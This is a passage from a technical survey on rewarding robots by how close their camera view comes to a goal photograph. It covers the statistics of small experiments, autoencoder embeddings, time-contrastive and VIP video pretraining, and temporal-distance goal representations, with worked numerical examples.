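Many of these experiments rest on a few dozen attempts, so chance alone can produce sizeable differences. If a method succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over n independent episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 episodes at 80% success,

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points. Around 95% of such tests would land within 11 points of the true rate. When two methods both succeed about 80% of the time and each gets its own 50 episodes, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so a gap of less than 16 points could easily be luck. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

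Toso and colleagues tested DINO-WM in a maze with 50 pairs of starting points and goals. It reached 80% of the goals without distractors, and they report a 2.5% loss when coloured dots moved through the maze. That is 2.5% of 80%, or 2 percentage points. With 50 pairs, this is a difference of one episode, which is very weak evidence about whether the dots mattered.

Tests on robots are often smaller still. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), DINO-WM succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with unfamiliar distractors in view, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The retrying result from RT-Sketch is more reliable, even with only 15 trials per policy. The rates of 67% and 13% correspond to 10 and 2 runs, and the 53-point gap is about three and a half times its standard error.

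The choice of episodes can matter as much as their number. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced LeWorldModel's published 96% success on Push-T with the original episodes, but got only 85% to 87% with other sets. They therefore also ran every altered episode without the alteration, keeping the same start, goal and random seed. This pairing prevents high success on an easy set of episodes from being mistaken for robustness.

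Testing on more episodes can't make up for having trained only one copy of an agent. Srivastava and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times in each of five houses, and 5 of the 25 DreamerV3 runs never learned even the original house. If they had trained DreamerV3 only once, they might have blamed a training failure on the new wallpaper.

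## Embeddings trained to reconstruct the image

The earliest systems to use latent distance got their embeddings from an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into an embedding and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the image from it. Training needs no labels because the original image is the target output. The drawback is that an accurate reconstruction requires the embedding to include irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper behind a mug.

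### How RIG works

Nair and colleagues built their 2018 method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), on a variational autoencoder. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in an image's embedding, and the decoder reconstructs the image from numbers drawn at random with those means and spreads. RIG has four steps.

1. The robot moves at random while a camera records it. Most of the simulated tasks used 10,000 images.
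2. The autoencoder learns to compress and redraw these images.
3. The robot practises without goal photographs. It draws a random embedding from the range the encoder normally produces, treats it as an imagined goal, and learns from the negative latent distance to it.
4. At test time the embedding of a person's goal photograph replaces the imagined goal.

In a puck-pushing task on a real robot arm, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that used pixel distance. The two methods also differed in other ways, but in a simulated pushing task where only the reward changed, latent distance led to faster learning than pixel distance.

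Nair and colleagues also tried weighting each number in the embedding by the certainty the encoder assigned to it. This did worse than weighting all the numbers equally, perhaps because numbers with very high certainty produced enormous penalties. Certainty also doesn't measure relevance, since an encoder can assign high certainty to numbers that describe the wallpaper.

### Why every pixel counts alike

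The autoencoder learns by minimising

L = −E[log p(o | z)] + β · D_KL(q(z | o) ‖ p(z))

where o is the image, z is its embedding, q is the encoder's output and p(z) is a standard bell curve. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for information: it grows as the encoder's output for an image departs from the bell curve it could have given without looking. The number β sets the price.

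The decoder predicts each pixel separately, so the reconstruction error is a plain sum over pixels:

−log p(o | z) = Σᵢ −log p(oᵢ | z)

The reconstruction loss adds up the errors of all pixels, without giving a pixel more weight for belonging to a mug. Training favors encoding a detail only if it reduces the total error by more than the penalty for the added information.

For example, the mug might cover 1% of a 100 × 100 pixel photograph and the background 60%. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. RIG measured each pixel's error with cross-entropy, but this example uses squared error, which makes the arithmetic easier and adds up over pixels in the same way.

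| What the decoder gets wrong | Pixels | Error per pixel | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the mug and paints bare table | 100 | 0.5 | 25 |
| It paints the background slightly too dark | 6,000 | 0.1 | 60 |
| It gets the background as wrong as the mug | 6,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 |

Leaving out the mug entirely adds less error than getting the background shade wrong by more than √(25 / 6,000) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5% of the brightness range. The shade also takes only one number to record, while the mug's position in the image takes two. An encoder with limited space will therefore record the shade first.

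This applies only to details that vary between images. If every training image shows the same wallpaper in the same light, the decoder can learn the wallpaper, and the embedding doesn't need to encode it. This was true of RIG, where each robot practised in a single unchanging scene.

*StarWM*, a study of world models by Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), includes a test in which the scenery varies. A shape jumped to a random position at every step in front of random video frames, while the agent's actions changed the shape's form, size and colour. The position was useless for prediction, but DreamerV3, which learns partly by reconstructing images, recorded it almost exactly. After 15 steps of imagined actions, its predictions retained little information about what the shape was.

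*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) found a similar mismatch in image recognition. Classifiers did better with the part of the data that explained the least pixel variation than with the part that explained the most, and autoencoders learned the useful features last.

### Separating the scene from what changes in it

RIG failed when the scene varied between attempts. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) gave the puck in a simulated pushing task a new random colour on each attempt, and RIG never improved on its initial random behaviour. Many of its imagined goals were impossible, such as a red puck at the target when the only puck on the table was blue.

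Their fix, the context-conditioned autoencoder, encodes the first frame of each attempt as a context c. A second encoder uses c to encode the current frame as z, and the decoder reconstructs the current frame from both. The information penalty applies only to z, so the model can reconstruct the frame with the smallest penalty by storing everything that stays fixed during an attempt in c and using z for what changes.

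The robot uses the same context for the current view and the goal, so the context drops out of the distance:

‖(z_t, c) − (z_g, c)‖ = ‖z_t − z_g‖

This removes the puck's colour, the wallpaper and any lighting that stays constant during the attempt. In the simulated task, the new method performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the puck's true position.

It doesn't remove anything that changes during an attempt, such as a flickering lamp, a video on the wall or a book that someone moves. A goal photograph from another day is also a problem, because the autoencoder learned from pairs of frames from the same attempt, in which the lighting matched. The team artificially varied the colours of these pairs to cope with different times of day, but that doesn't teach the encoder to match a sunny photograph with a dark room. If the lamp is on in the photograph and off in the first frame, the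 difference can still end up in z_g.

The evidence from a real robot is mixed. After about three hours of recorded practice with 20 objects, the new method left objects a median of 14.0 cm from the goal, compared with 17.1 cm for RIG. With ten trials each and a spread of 7 to 8 cm, chance could easily explain that gap. The difference is more convincing when measured in the camera image, where objects ended an average of 57 pixels from their intended positions, compared with 94 for RIG. With 40 trials each, that gap is about four standard errors.

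### Redrawing only the difference

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Suraj Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) uses a world model that encodes the current view and the goal image together in a joint embedding. (A different Nair, Ashvin, led the work on RIG.) The decoder reconstructs only the goal image minus the current view. To plan, the method predicts how each action will change the joint embedding and searches for actions that bring it close to the embedding of the goal paired with itself, where the difference is zero.

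In the mug example, subtraction turns all 6,000 background pixels into zeros if the background is the same in both images. The mug leaves two patches, one where it is and one where it should be. Ignoring these patches adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 to the reconstruction error, while ignoring the background adds nothing, so training now favors recording the mug.

An object that has stayed in place cancels too, but a book that has moved since the photograph leaves two patches of its own. A change in lighting is worse. If the lamp makes the background 0.1 darker than in the photograph, the background again contributes 60, more than the mug. Nair and colleagues expected changing light and moving distractors to remain a problem, and thought a person would probably have to specify which kinds of variation matter.

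They had a further reason to predict the difference, which is that a planner doesn't need equally good predictions for every plan. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best plan and cᵢ the true cost of a worse one. The planner is sure to choose a plan within ε of the best if the model misjudges the best plan by less than ε and every plan outside that margin by less than

(cᵢ − c₁) − ε

For example, if the best plan has a cost of 2, a bad one has a cost of 30 and ε is 3, the model's estimate for the bad plan can be off by up to 25. The difference image shrinks as the scene approaches the goal, which makes good plans easier to predict. Over 1,000 random action sequences, goal-aware prediction had the highest average error of the models compared, but by far the lowest error on the ten best sequences.

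Nair and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with blocks and a door, running 200 trials per task. On three of the four, it did 10 to 20 percentage points better than RIG, an ordinary world model, and a model trained to predict actions.

### Keeping noise out of practice goals

Distractors cause another problem for agents that set their own goals. To learn varied skills, these agents often prefer goals that look new, and a television showing random pictures always looks new. Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, put an agent in three simulated rooms with a television it could switch on, which showed random photographs from a set of 50,000. With one method of seeking novelty, 80% of the practice goals showed the television switched on. The agent couldn't reach these goals because it had no control over which photograph came next.

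GRIMGEP groups the images the agent has seen and tracks its success on goals from each group. It measures learning progress as the absolute difference between average success in the earlier and later halves of a recent period. For example, progress is 0.4 if success at reaching a clock rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0 if success at matching the television stays at 0.1. The agent practises mostly on groups where its success is changing, including those where it is getting worse and needs to relearn a skill.

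This cut the share of television goals from 80% to 10%. The agent's score on 20 test goals, which measured how well the objects in its final view matched those in the goal image, rose from 0.15 to 0.48. Learning progress wasn't the only cause, because the agent also avoided the television when it chose among the groups at random, though it then explored less of the other rooms.

GRIMGEP removes unreachable goals from practice but still compares images by their latent distance in a variational autoencoder. If a person's goal photograph shows the television, the picture on its screen can affect that distance.

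### Good pictures and poor policies

In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an embedding that reproduces images well is also good for control. They recorded simulated bodies walking and running, with and without the distractions of the Distracting Control Suite. They trained encoders in several ways, froze them, and trained policies on the resulting embeddings to copy the recorded actions. The tests used new distractors of the same kinds as in training.

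These are average scores for a two-legged walker, with policies that copied an expert:

| How the encoder learned | No distractors | Still distractors | Moving distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the image (autoencoder) | 932 | 529 | 294 |
| Predicting the action between two frames | 947 | 924 | 883 |
| Together with the policy, by copying actions | 948 | 932 | 913 |

Without distractors, the autoencoder did almost as well as the others. With moving distractors it lost more than two thirds of its score, while action prediction lost about 7%.

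To see why, Ortiz and colleagues trained new decoders to recover either the image or the true state of the body from each frozen embedding. Across the walking and running tasks, the autoencoder's embeddings gave the most accurate images but poor estimates of the body's state. Embeddings from action prediction and copying gave the worst images and the best estimates of the state. With only 64 numbers in each embedding, storing details of the scenery seems to have left too little room for the body's state, as in the example of the mug and the background.

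Action prediction didn't have a clear advantage for every body. With moving distractors and expert recordings, a running cheetah scored 250 with action prediction and 228 with the autoencoder, down from 824 and 543. On a humanoid, both nearly failed. When expert recordings were plentiful, no separately trained encoder beat plain copying overall, although training the encoder separately did help when the policy had only 20 recordings. Like the Distracting Control Suite, the benchmark has no goal images, so it doesn't test latent distance as a reward.

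### What newer world models do

RIG and its repairs are now mostly of historical interest, but reconstruction is still used. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that the Dreamer family and several newer world models still learn by reconstructing images. Zhang and colleagues also keep the decoder in *StarWM*, but train it to reconstruct only the regions that a separately trained attention map selects.

Other models drop the decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction error with a comparison between the image's embedding and an estimate of it from the model's internal state. Training pushes matching entries of the embedding and the estimate to agree, and different entries to be uncorrelated. On five control tasks with the important objects shrunk, in one case to a twelfth of their normal size, the model scored well above DreamerV3. It also trained about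 1.6 times as fast because it didn't have to reconstruct images.

A model trained to predict embeddings, as LeWorldModel is, can make perfect predictions without learning anything useful if its encoder gives every image the same embedding. To prevent this, LeWorldModel also trains the embeddings to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. DINO-WM avoids the problem because its encoder stays fixed during training.

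*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), a theoretical analysis, recommends comparing embeddings rather than reconstructing images when the irrelevant parts of the data vary a lot. It recommends reconstruction when those parts vary little and nobody knows which artificial changes to the images would help training.

But dropping the decoder doesn't make a model ignore distractors. In the stable-worldmodel tests, where a new canvas colour made most of LeWorldModel's plans fail, Maes and colleagues also added distracting squares to Push-T. Planning still worked with a few squares, but got worse rapidly as more were added.

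In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026) point out that an object's position can be easy to recover from an embedding yet barely affect the distance between two embeddings. They train the encoder so that distances between embeddings follow distances between the true task states, which improved on LeWorldModel's planning in both manipulation and navigation. However, this requires choosing which parts of the state matter and supplying their values during training.

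## With video only: learning from timing and several camera views

An autoencoder has to store the wallpaper so that it can redraw it. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without redrawing images, by making the embeddings of some pairs of images close together and those of other pairs far apart. The choice of pairs largely determines what the embedding ignores. With video, pairs can be chosen based on when each frame was recorded, so nobody has to label images or record a robot's actions.

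### Two cameras and one clock

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an encoder this way on videos of people pouring drinks.

1. Two smartphones film the same activity. One showed the scene as the person pouring saw it, while the other moved around freely. An app kept the recordings synchronised.
2. The training program picks a frame from one camera, called the anchor.
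3. It takes the frame that the other camera recorded at the same moment, called the positive. This frame usually looks quite different from the anchor.
4. It takes a frame from another moment of the same recording, called the negative. If the moments are close together, this frame looks almost the same as the anchor.
5. It adjusts the encoder so that the anchor's embedding, a list of 32 numbers, moves towards the positive's and away from the negative's.

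The last step minimises the triplet loss:

L = max(0, ‖e(a) − e(p)‖² − ‖e(a) − e(n)‖² + α)

Here e is the encoder, and a, p and n are the anchor, positive and negative. The loss reaches zero when the anchor's squared distance to the negative exceeds its squared distance to the positive by the margin α, which Sermanet and colleagues set to 0.2. The triplet then has no further effect on training.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that follows the camera angle and one that follows how full the cup is.

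| Encoder | Anchor | Positive | Negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.6) | 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.44 |
| Ignores the angle | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.6) | 0 − 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.19 |
| Also stretches fullness five times | (0, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3.0) | 0 − 0.25 + 0.2 < 0, so 0 |

Even after the encoder learns to ignore the camera angle, the margin keeps the loss above zero until the encoder also magnifies the small difference between a cup at one moment and the same cup a moment later. In the mug scene example, training has changed the weights on the squared differences from (1, 1) to (0, 25) without anyone having to identify the cup.

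### What a second camera removes

The loss discourages the encoder from recording anything that differs between two simultaneous frames. Sermanet and colleagues list viewpoint, scale, occlusion, motion blur, lighting and background as such differences. The background can differ because a moving camera captures a different part of the wall behind the table.

They argue that the encoder can tell neighbouring frames apart only by the level of the liquid or the position of hands and objects. That holds if nothing else in the room changes, but a wall clock visible to both cameras would let the encoder identify every moment without using the cup. The loss treats each detail of the mug scene as follows.

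| Detail | Between the two cameras | Over time | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle, wall behind the table | Differs | Varies with the camera | Discourages recording it |
| Mug that someone is moving | Same | Changes | Encourages recording it |
| Book that someone is moving, flickering lamp, video that both cameras can see | Same | Changes | Encourages recording it |
| Book or lamp that stays as it is throughout the recording | Same | Same | None |

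The last row matters for goal photographs. As with the context-conditioned autoencoder, every comparison in training is within one recording. The invariance to lighting therefore covers differences between cameras, such as exposure or shadow direction, but may not cover differences between days.

The method can also discard useful details. If only one camera can see the mug's handle, the handle differs between simultaneous views, just as the wallpaper does.

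### How well the embedding followed the pouring

Sermanet and colleagues trained on 133 recordings of about five seconds each, 11 minutes in total, and tested on 30 others. For every frame of one test video, they looked up the frame with the nearest embedding in another video. The alignment error is the distance between that frame and the corresponding stage of the pouring, as a share of that stage's length. The classification error is how often the two frames differed on five facts, such as whether a hand was touching the container or whether liquid was flowing.

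| Embedding | Alignment error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| General network trained to recognise objects in photos | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Network trained to judge whether frames are in order | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Time-contrastive, one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Time-contrastive, two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% |

The general network did no better than chance at matching stages, although the time-contrastive encoders started from that network. The one-camera version used the same footage but took its positives from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and its negatives from further away in time. It came close to the two-camera version on the five facts but was much worse at matching stages.

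The averages hide how often the two-camera encoder misjudged whether the receiving cup had liquid in it. It was wrong about this 31.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a random choice. By contrast, it was wrong only 7.8% of the time about whether a hand was touching the container. The errors about the cup matter because a goal photo for a pouring task is supposed to show what that cup contains.

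### Teaching a robot to pour

For the robot experiment, Sermanet and colleagues trained a new encoder on about an hour of video: 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people moving, tipping and spilling cups, and 20 minutes of a robot arm handling cups. They found the robot clips important for matching a robot's pouring to a human's.

The robot then watched one video of a person pouring. Its goal was a whole sequence of images, with a separate target for each moment. If v_t is the embedding of frame t of the demonstration and w_t the embedding of the robot's camera view at the same step, the reward is

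R = −α‖w_t − v_t‖² − β√(γ + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

The weights α and β are set by hand (this α is not the margin), and γ is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the embeddings are far apart, and the square root dominates when they are close. With both weights at 1, a distance of 10 contributes 100 through the first term and about 10 through the second. A distance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 and about 0.1, so the second term still gives the robot an incentive to correct small errors.

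The robot poured beads, and the team weighed the beads that landed in the cup, out of a maximum of 189 grams. With the two-camera embedding, the robot poured consistently well after ten rounds of ten attempts using one demonstration, and after 20 rounds using another. It failed with every other embedding, including the one-camera version trained on the same videos. Each result is an average of only four runs, but the same pattern appeared with both demonstrations.

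Training with several cameras doesn't guarantee invariance to every angle. In a separate experiment on copying human poses, the training cameras were at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The error rose when the team tested at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, though the system still worked.

### VIP: distance as time remaining

Most video comes from a single camera. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) developed VIP, a method for such footage. They trained it on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. The clips totaled 4.3 million frames and showed no robots, and VIP used no action labels or descriptions.

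VIP treats the last frame of a clip as a goal image and assumes that the person was working towards it. Training then tries to make an earlier frame's distance from the goal reflect how many frames remain. Write d(o) for the latent distance ‖e(o) − e(g)‖ between frame o and the goal frame g. The loss has two parts:

L = (1 − γ) · mean d(o₀) + log mean exp(1 + γ·d(o′) − d(o))

The first part reduces the distance from the opening frame o₀ to the goal. The second compares a frame o with the next frame, o′, and grows when d(o) is less than 1 + γ·d(o′). This makes each frame about one step farther from the goal than the next. With a discount γ of 0.98, the ideal distances for the last three frames before the goal are 2.94, 1.98 and 1.

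If the next frame has a distance of 5, the current frame should be at 1 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.9. If the encoder puts it at 7, the exponential is e^−1.1 ≈ 0.3. If the encoder puts it at 4, closer to the goal than the frame that follows, the exponential is e^1.9 ≈ 6.7. Training penalizes the second error far more, which smooths out false progress.

The formula above follows the released code. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TimeRewarder* that the equation printed in the VIP paper has different signs. They also prove that the loss has no lower limit, because multiplying all the ideal distances by an ever larger constant keeps reducing it. In practice, they often saw distances that were roughly right except for a constant factor. This factor doesn't change which plan comes out best, but it makes a fixed stopping threshold meaningless.

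VIP has no second camera view from which to learn which details to ignore. Its training favors recording details that help predict the time remaining, such as daylight that fades as the work proceeds, over details that don't, such as a wall that never changes. Any invariance to viewpoint has to come from the variety of the footage.

### Using VIP as a reward

The reward for one step is the reduction in distance to the goal image:

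r = d(o_t) − d(o_{t+1})

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a planner that sums them ranks plans exactly as it would by final latent distance alone.

Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each seen from three camera positions. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration from the same camera, so the background matched. The planner tried out actions in the simulator, which eliminated prediction errors. With VIP's distance, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more candidate plans. With the other pretrained embeddings, more search often made the results worse, because the planner found ways to produce images that scored well without completing the task.

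One of those embeddings, R3M, learned from the same Ego4D clips using a one-camera time-contrastive loss and written descriptions, so the choice of videos can't explain VIP's advantage over it.

The team used VIP's rewards to decide which parts of about 20 demonstrations a real robot arm should copy most closely. The robot folded a towel in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 when it copied every part equally. With R3M instead of VIP, it never succeeded, whether or not it used the rewards. The goal was the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames, which reduces the influence of accidental details in any one frame.

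VIP's distance still depends on the camera. For 8 of the 12 tasks in the simulated kitchen, it agreed closely with a hand-written reward from at least one of the three cameras, but not necessarily from all three. The distance also doesn't fall steadily. In successful robot demonstrations, it rose on 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M. The curves were more irregular on Ego4D. Ma and colleagues explain that a random 50-frame excerpt of everyday life often doesn't show one task from start to finish, so its last frame isn't a goal anyone was pursuing. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) also warns that counting frames to the goal can work less well on large video collections.

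VIP's distance is also the same in both directions, as if putting a mug back on the table were as easy as knocking it off. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but saw no practical harm from it. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), which tested other embeddings, gives more cause for concern. In an environment called Cup, planners that used ordinary embedding distance failed in 38% to 52% of trials on the farthest goals, mostly because they did something irreversible. A distance that included the difficulty of getting back reduced the failures to zero.

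### Newer tests: failed attempts and moved cameras

Liu and colleagues tested VIP on failed attempts, which are harder to judge than successful demonstrations. In one simulation, a robot arm made the right motion for opening a window but never touched the handle. VIP's measure of progress still rose because the attempt looked similar to a real success.

Their own method, TimeRewarder, learns from pairs of frames in either order. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, it predicts

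(v − u) / (T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 counts as +0.4, and the reverse counts as −0.4. The reversed pairs serve as examples of things going wrong, even though every video shows a success. When Liu and colleagues left these pairs out, performance fell sharply on two tasks where robots often fail to grasp an object.

TimeRewarder did better than VIP on all ten simulated tasks, with both methods learning from 100 demonstrations per task. The robot also received a signal when it succeeded. TimeRewarder requires videos of the task itself instead of a goal image, so it avoids the problem of irrelevant details in the goal photo. Like VIP, it has trouble with motions that go back and forth. If a hand passes the same spot four steps and one step before the end, the two moments look the same in a single frame, and the prediction settles at about 2.5, the average.

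*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much camera and lighting changes alter rewards learned from video. The method, DiTaR, trains one encoder with a written description of the task available, so it has to record only what the description leaves out. A second encoder then has to recover the missing task information from the video, and the reward uses only the second encoder's embedding. The table shows how much the reward changed when the team altered real videos of successful attempts.

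| Change to the video | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by 8 degrees | 4.3% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Strong change of lighting | 1.6% | 29.5% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Segments of the video put in the wrong order | −7.0% | −11.8% | −1.6% | +19.1% |

The last row is a check on the other two, because a reward that never changed would look perfectly robust in them. Although DiTaR is the most stable of the four, turning the camera slightly still changed its reward more than half as much as scrambling the order of events did. In simulated videos the two effects were about equal, at 28.3% and 28.9%. All four rewards are computed from video without a goal photo, so these numbers don't apply directly to latent distance.

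Some newer systems give the model the camera's position instead of training it to ignore the viewpoint. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) added the camera's geometry to a model that estimates task progress. On a cube-picking task with a changed field of view, this reduced the error by about 21% compared with training on images alone. Extra cameras don't always bring a clear gain. *MVR* (2026) used a reward based on several views and raised average success on ten simulated tasks from 35% to 42%, but each method had five training runs and each figure had a spread of 7 points, so the difference could be chance.

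Other tests of robustness are small. *RARM* (2026) applies glare, a colour tint, a black box over part of the image and a warped perspective to a single successful attempt, and reports that the progress estimates remain steady.

There is encouraging evidence that a goal photo can come from a different camera. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025), a small robot car approached targets shown in goal images taken from above. Phone photos with different lighting didn't hurt its performance. But that system learned by reinforcement learning, which gave it far more information than passive video would.

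In *VIBR*, Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023) question whether embeddings should be invariant to the view. Two views with the same embedding must give the same prediction, but views with different embeddings can also give the same prediction, so requiring only the predictions to agree constrains the network less. Their method applies this weaker requirement to predicting future reward from several views, which requires rewards and actions. The weaker requirement doesn't help when measuring latent distance, because that compares the embeddings directly.

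Time-contrastive encoders and VIP now serve mainly as baselines. For example, *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with a time-contrastive encoder, and *SPOC* (2025) compares against VIP when tracking progress in videos of everyday activities. Many newer video-based rewards use written instructions or demonstrations of the task, which give more information about what matters than a goal photo alone. The older methods remain relevant for someone who has only video and a photo.

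### Choosing cameras, negatives and a test

The cameras should differ in whatever the comparison ought to ignore, and both should see everything the task depends on. One should resemble the robot's camera and the other the camera that will take the goal photo. Moving one camera during the recording gives more variety than keeping both fixed. If a television is playing in the room, it helps to keep it out of one camera's view. The screen then differs between simultaneous frames, so the loss discourages encoding it, whereas the loss would encourage encoding a screen that both cameras could see.

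Negatives should come from the same recording as the anchor, as they did in Sermanet and colleagues' work. If they come from another kitchen, the encoder can distinguish them by the wallpaper, so training can encourage it to encode wallpaper. VIP's training includes some frames from other videos, which may make it more sensitive to a goal photo taken in another room.

The time gap between a frame and its negative also matters. If the gap is only a few hundredths of a second, nothing relevant may have changed, and the encoder can separate the frames only by noise or by something like a wall clock. If every negative is far away in time, the encoder doesn't have to learn fine differences. It also helps to leave out moments when the scene has returned to an earlier state. If someone lifts the mug and puts it back in the same place, pushing the before and after frames apart teaches the encoder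 to rely on something other than the mug's position.

A deliberate failure is a simple way to test the finished distance. Someone can film the robot's arm making the motions of placing the mug while the mug stays put. If the distance to the goal photo falls as much as it does in a real success, the encoder is tracking the arm. A smaller fall may be legitimate when the attempt gets part of the way. In a simulated basketball task where the robot grasped the ball but never lifted it, TimeRewarder gave partial credit and VIP gave none, which Liu and colleagues counted in TimeRewarder's favour. A failed attempt should therefore end at a clearly greater distance than a successful one filmed with the same camera and the same clutter.

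## With recorded behaviour: representing a goal by how long it takes to reach

VIP's distance approximates the number of frames that people in the training videos took to finish. If the recordings also contain actions, a learner can estimate a more useful quantity called the temporal distance, which is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another. This distance does not depend on appearance. Two views from opposite sides of a wall can be fifty steps apart even though they look almost the same. Turning on a lamp can change every pixel without adding any steps between the robot and its goal.

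In 2019, Florensa and colleagues trained an encoder to make the latent distance between two views equal the minimum number of steps needed to get from one to the other. In their task with a ball and a wall, this distance tracked the remaining steps all the way to the goal, whereas pixel difference did not. The ball still had trouble reaching goals far round the other side of the wall.

Park and colleagues describe a goal by its temporal distance from every state, not just the current one. They call this a dual goal representation.

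### A corridor with four positions

Suppose a robot moves one position per step along a corridor with four positions. Each row of the table is the representation of one goal.

| Goal | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two photos show the robot at position 3, one with the lamp on and one with it off. From position 1, the robot needs two steps to reach the place in either photo, and from position 2 it needs one. Both photos therefore get the list (2, 1, 0, 1), although nearly all their pixels differ.

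A single distance would not be enough. A robot at position 2 is one step from position 1 and one step from position 3, so it can't work out which way to go from the number 1 alone, but it can from the full lists of distances for those two goals, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 0, 1). *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that an embedding can predict distances perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions.

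### Why the list is sufficient and ignores noise

Park and colleagues prove sufficiency by constructing a policy that sees only the current state and the goal's list, f. For each action, the policy looks up how far the possible next states s′ are from the goal. It then picks the action with the highest

E[γ^f(s′)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes and γ is a discount slightly below 1. At position 2, with the list (2, 1, 0, 1) and γ = 0.9, a step left leads to position 1 and scores 0.9² = 0.81. A step right leads to position 3 and scores 0.9⁰ = 1, so the robot goes right. If the agent earns a reward of 1 on arrival, γ^f(s′) is exactly the value of s′ under the best policy, so this rule picks the best action. In a world with random outcomes, Park and colleagues define temporal distance from that value, as d = log_γ V, which keeps the argument valid.

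The policy in the proof requires knowledge of where each action leads. The theorem shows that the list contains enough information, but that information may still be hard for a network to use.

Noise invariance holds in the block model if the agent is rewarded when its hidden state matches the one in the goal image. Swapping the lit photo for the dark one then does not change the reward at any step, under any policy. The best achievable value from every starting point therefore stays the same, and so does every distance on the list.

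This proof depends on what counts as success. Suppose a timer switches the lamp every ten steps, and success means matching the whole photo, lamp included. If the lamp has just gone off, a robot at position 3 is zero steps from the dark photo and ten steps from the lit one, so the representation has to include the lamp's state. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the lighting is noise, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will identify the lighting as noise from recordings. A book that the robot can move also stays in the representation, because putting it back takes steps.

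### Learning the distances from recordings

A real robot has far too many possible states for a complete list. Park and colleagues approximate the list with two encoders, ψ for the current state and φ for the goal, and combine their outputs in an inner product:

V(s, g) = ψ(s)ᵀ φ(g)

The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. In the corridor, φ(g) could be the full list of distances and ψ(2) could be (0, 1, 0, 0), so the product gives the distance from position 2. The learned version compresses the list, usually to 256 numbers.

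1. The program takes one recorded step, consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and chooses a goal g. Half the time g is a later state from the same recording, 30% of the time it is a random state from the whole collection, and otherwise it is s itself.
2. It trains a network Q(s, a, g) to predict r + γV(s′, g), where r is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else.
3. It trains V(s, g) to match Q(s, a, g), but penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high, by a factor of nine in navigation tasks. V then follows the better recorded actions instead of the average one.
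4. It passes φ(g) to a separate policy, which learns from the same recordings by any standard method. The policy's training does not change φ.

With γ = 0.99, the correct value is −1 for a goal one step away and −1.99 for a goal two steps away, levelling off at −100 for very distant goals. Step 2 also lets the learner combine recordings. If one recording runs from position 1 to position 3 and another from 3 to 4, V can represent the distance from 1 to 4 even though no recording covers the whole trip.

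The reward in step 2 depends on reaching the goal observation itself, so training never directly marks a lit photo and a dark photo of the same place as equivalent. If the lighting flickers within recordings, similar movements lead to both photos, and the encoder can learn to treat them alike. If the lighting stays constant within each recording, no recorded path leads from the dark photo to the lit one. The learned distance may then be large even when the robot is in the right place.

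Choosing actions directly from V, without a separate policy, did worse on five of six tasks. In a task with a drawer, a window and a cube, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 71% with a separate policy. Park and colleagues explain that the inner product can be adequate for describing a goal but too limited for controlling a robot. In a maze, a walking robot's position is enough to describe where it should go, but choosing its next movement also requires all its joint angles.

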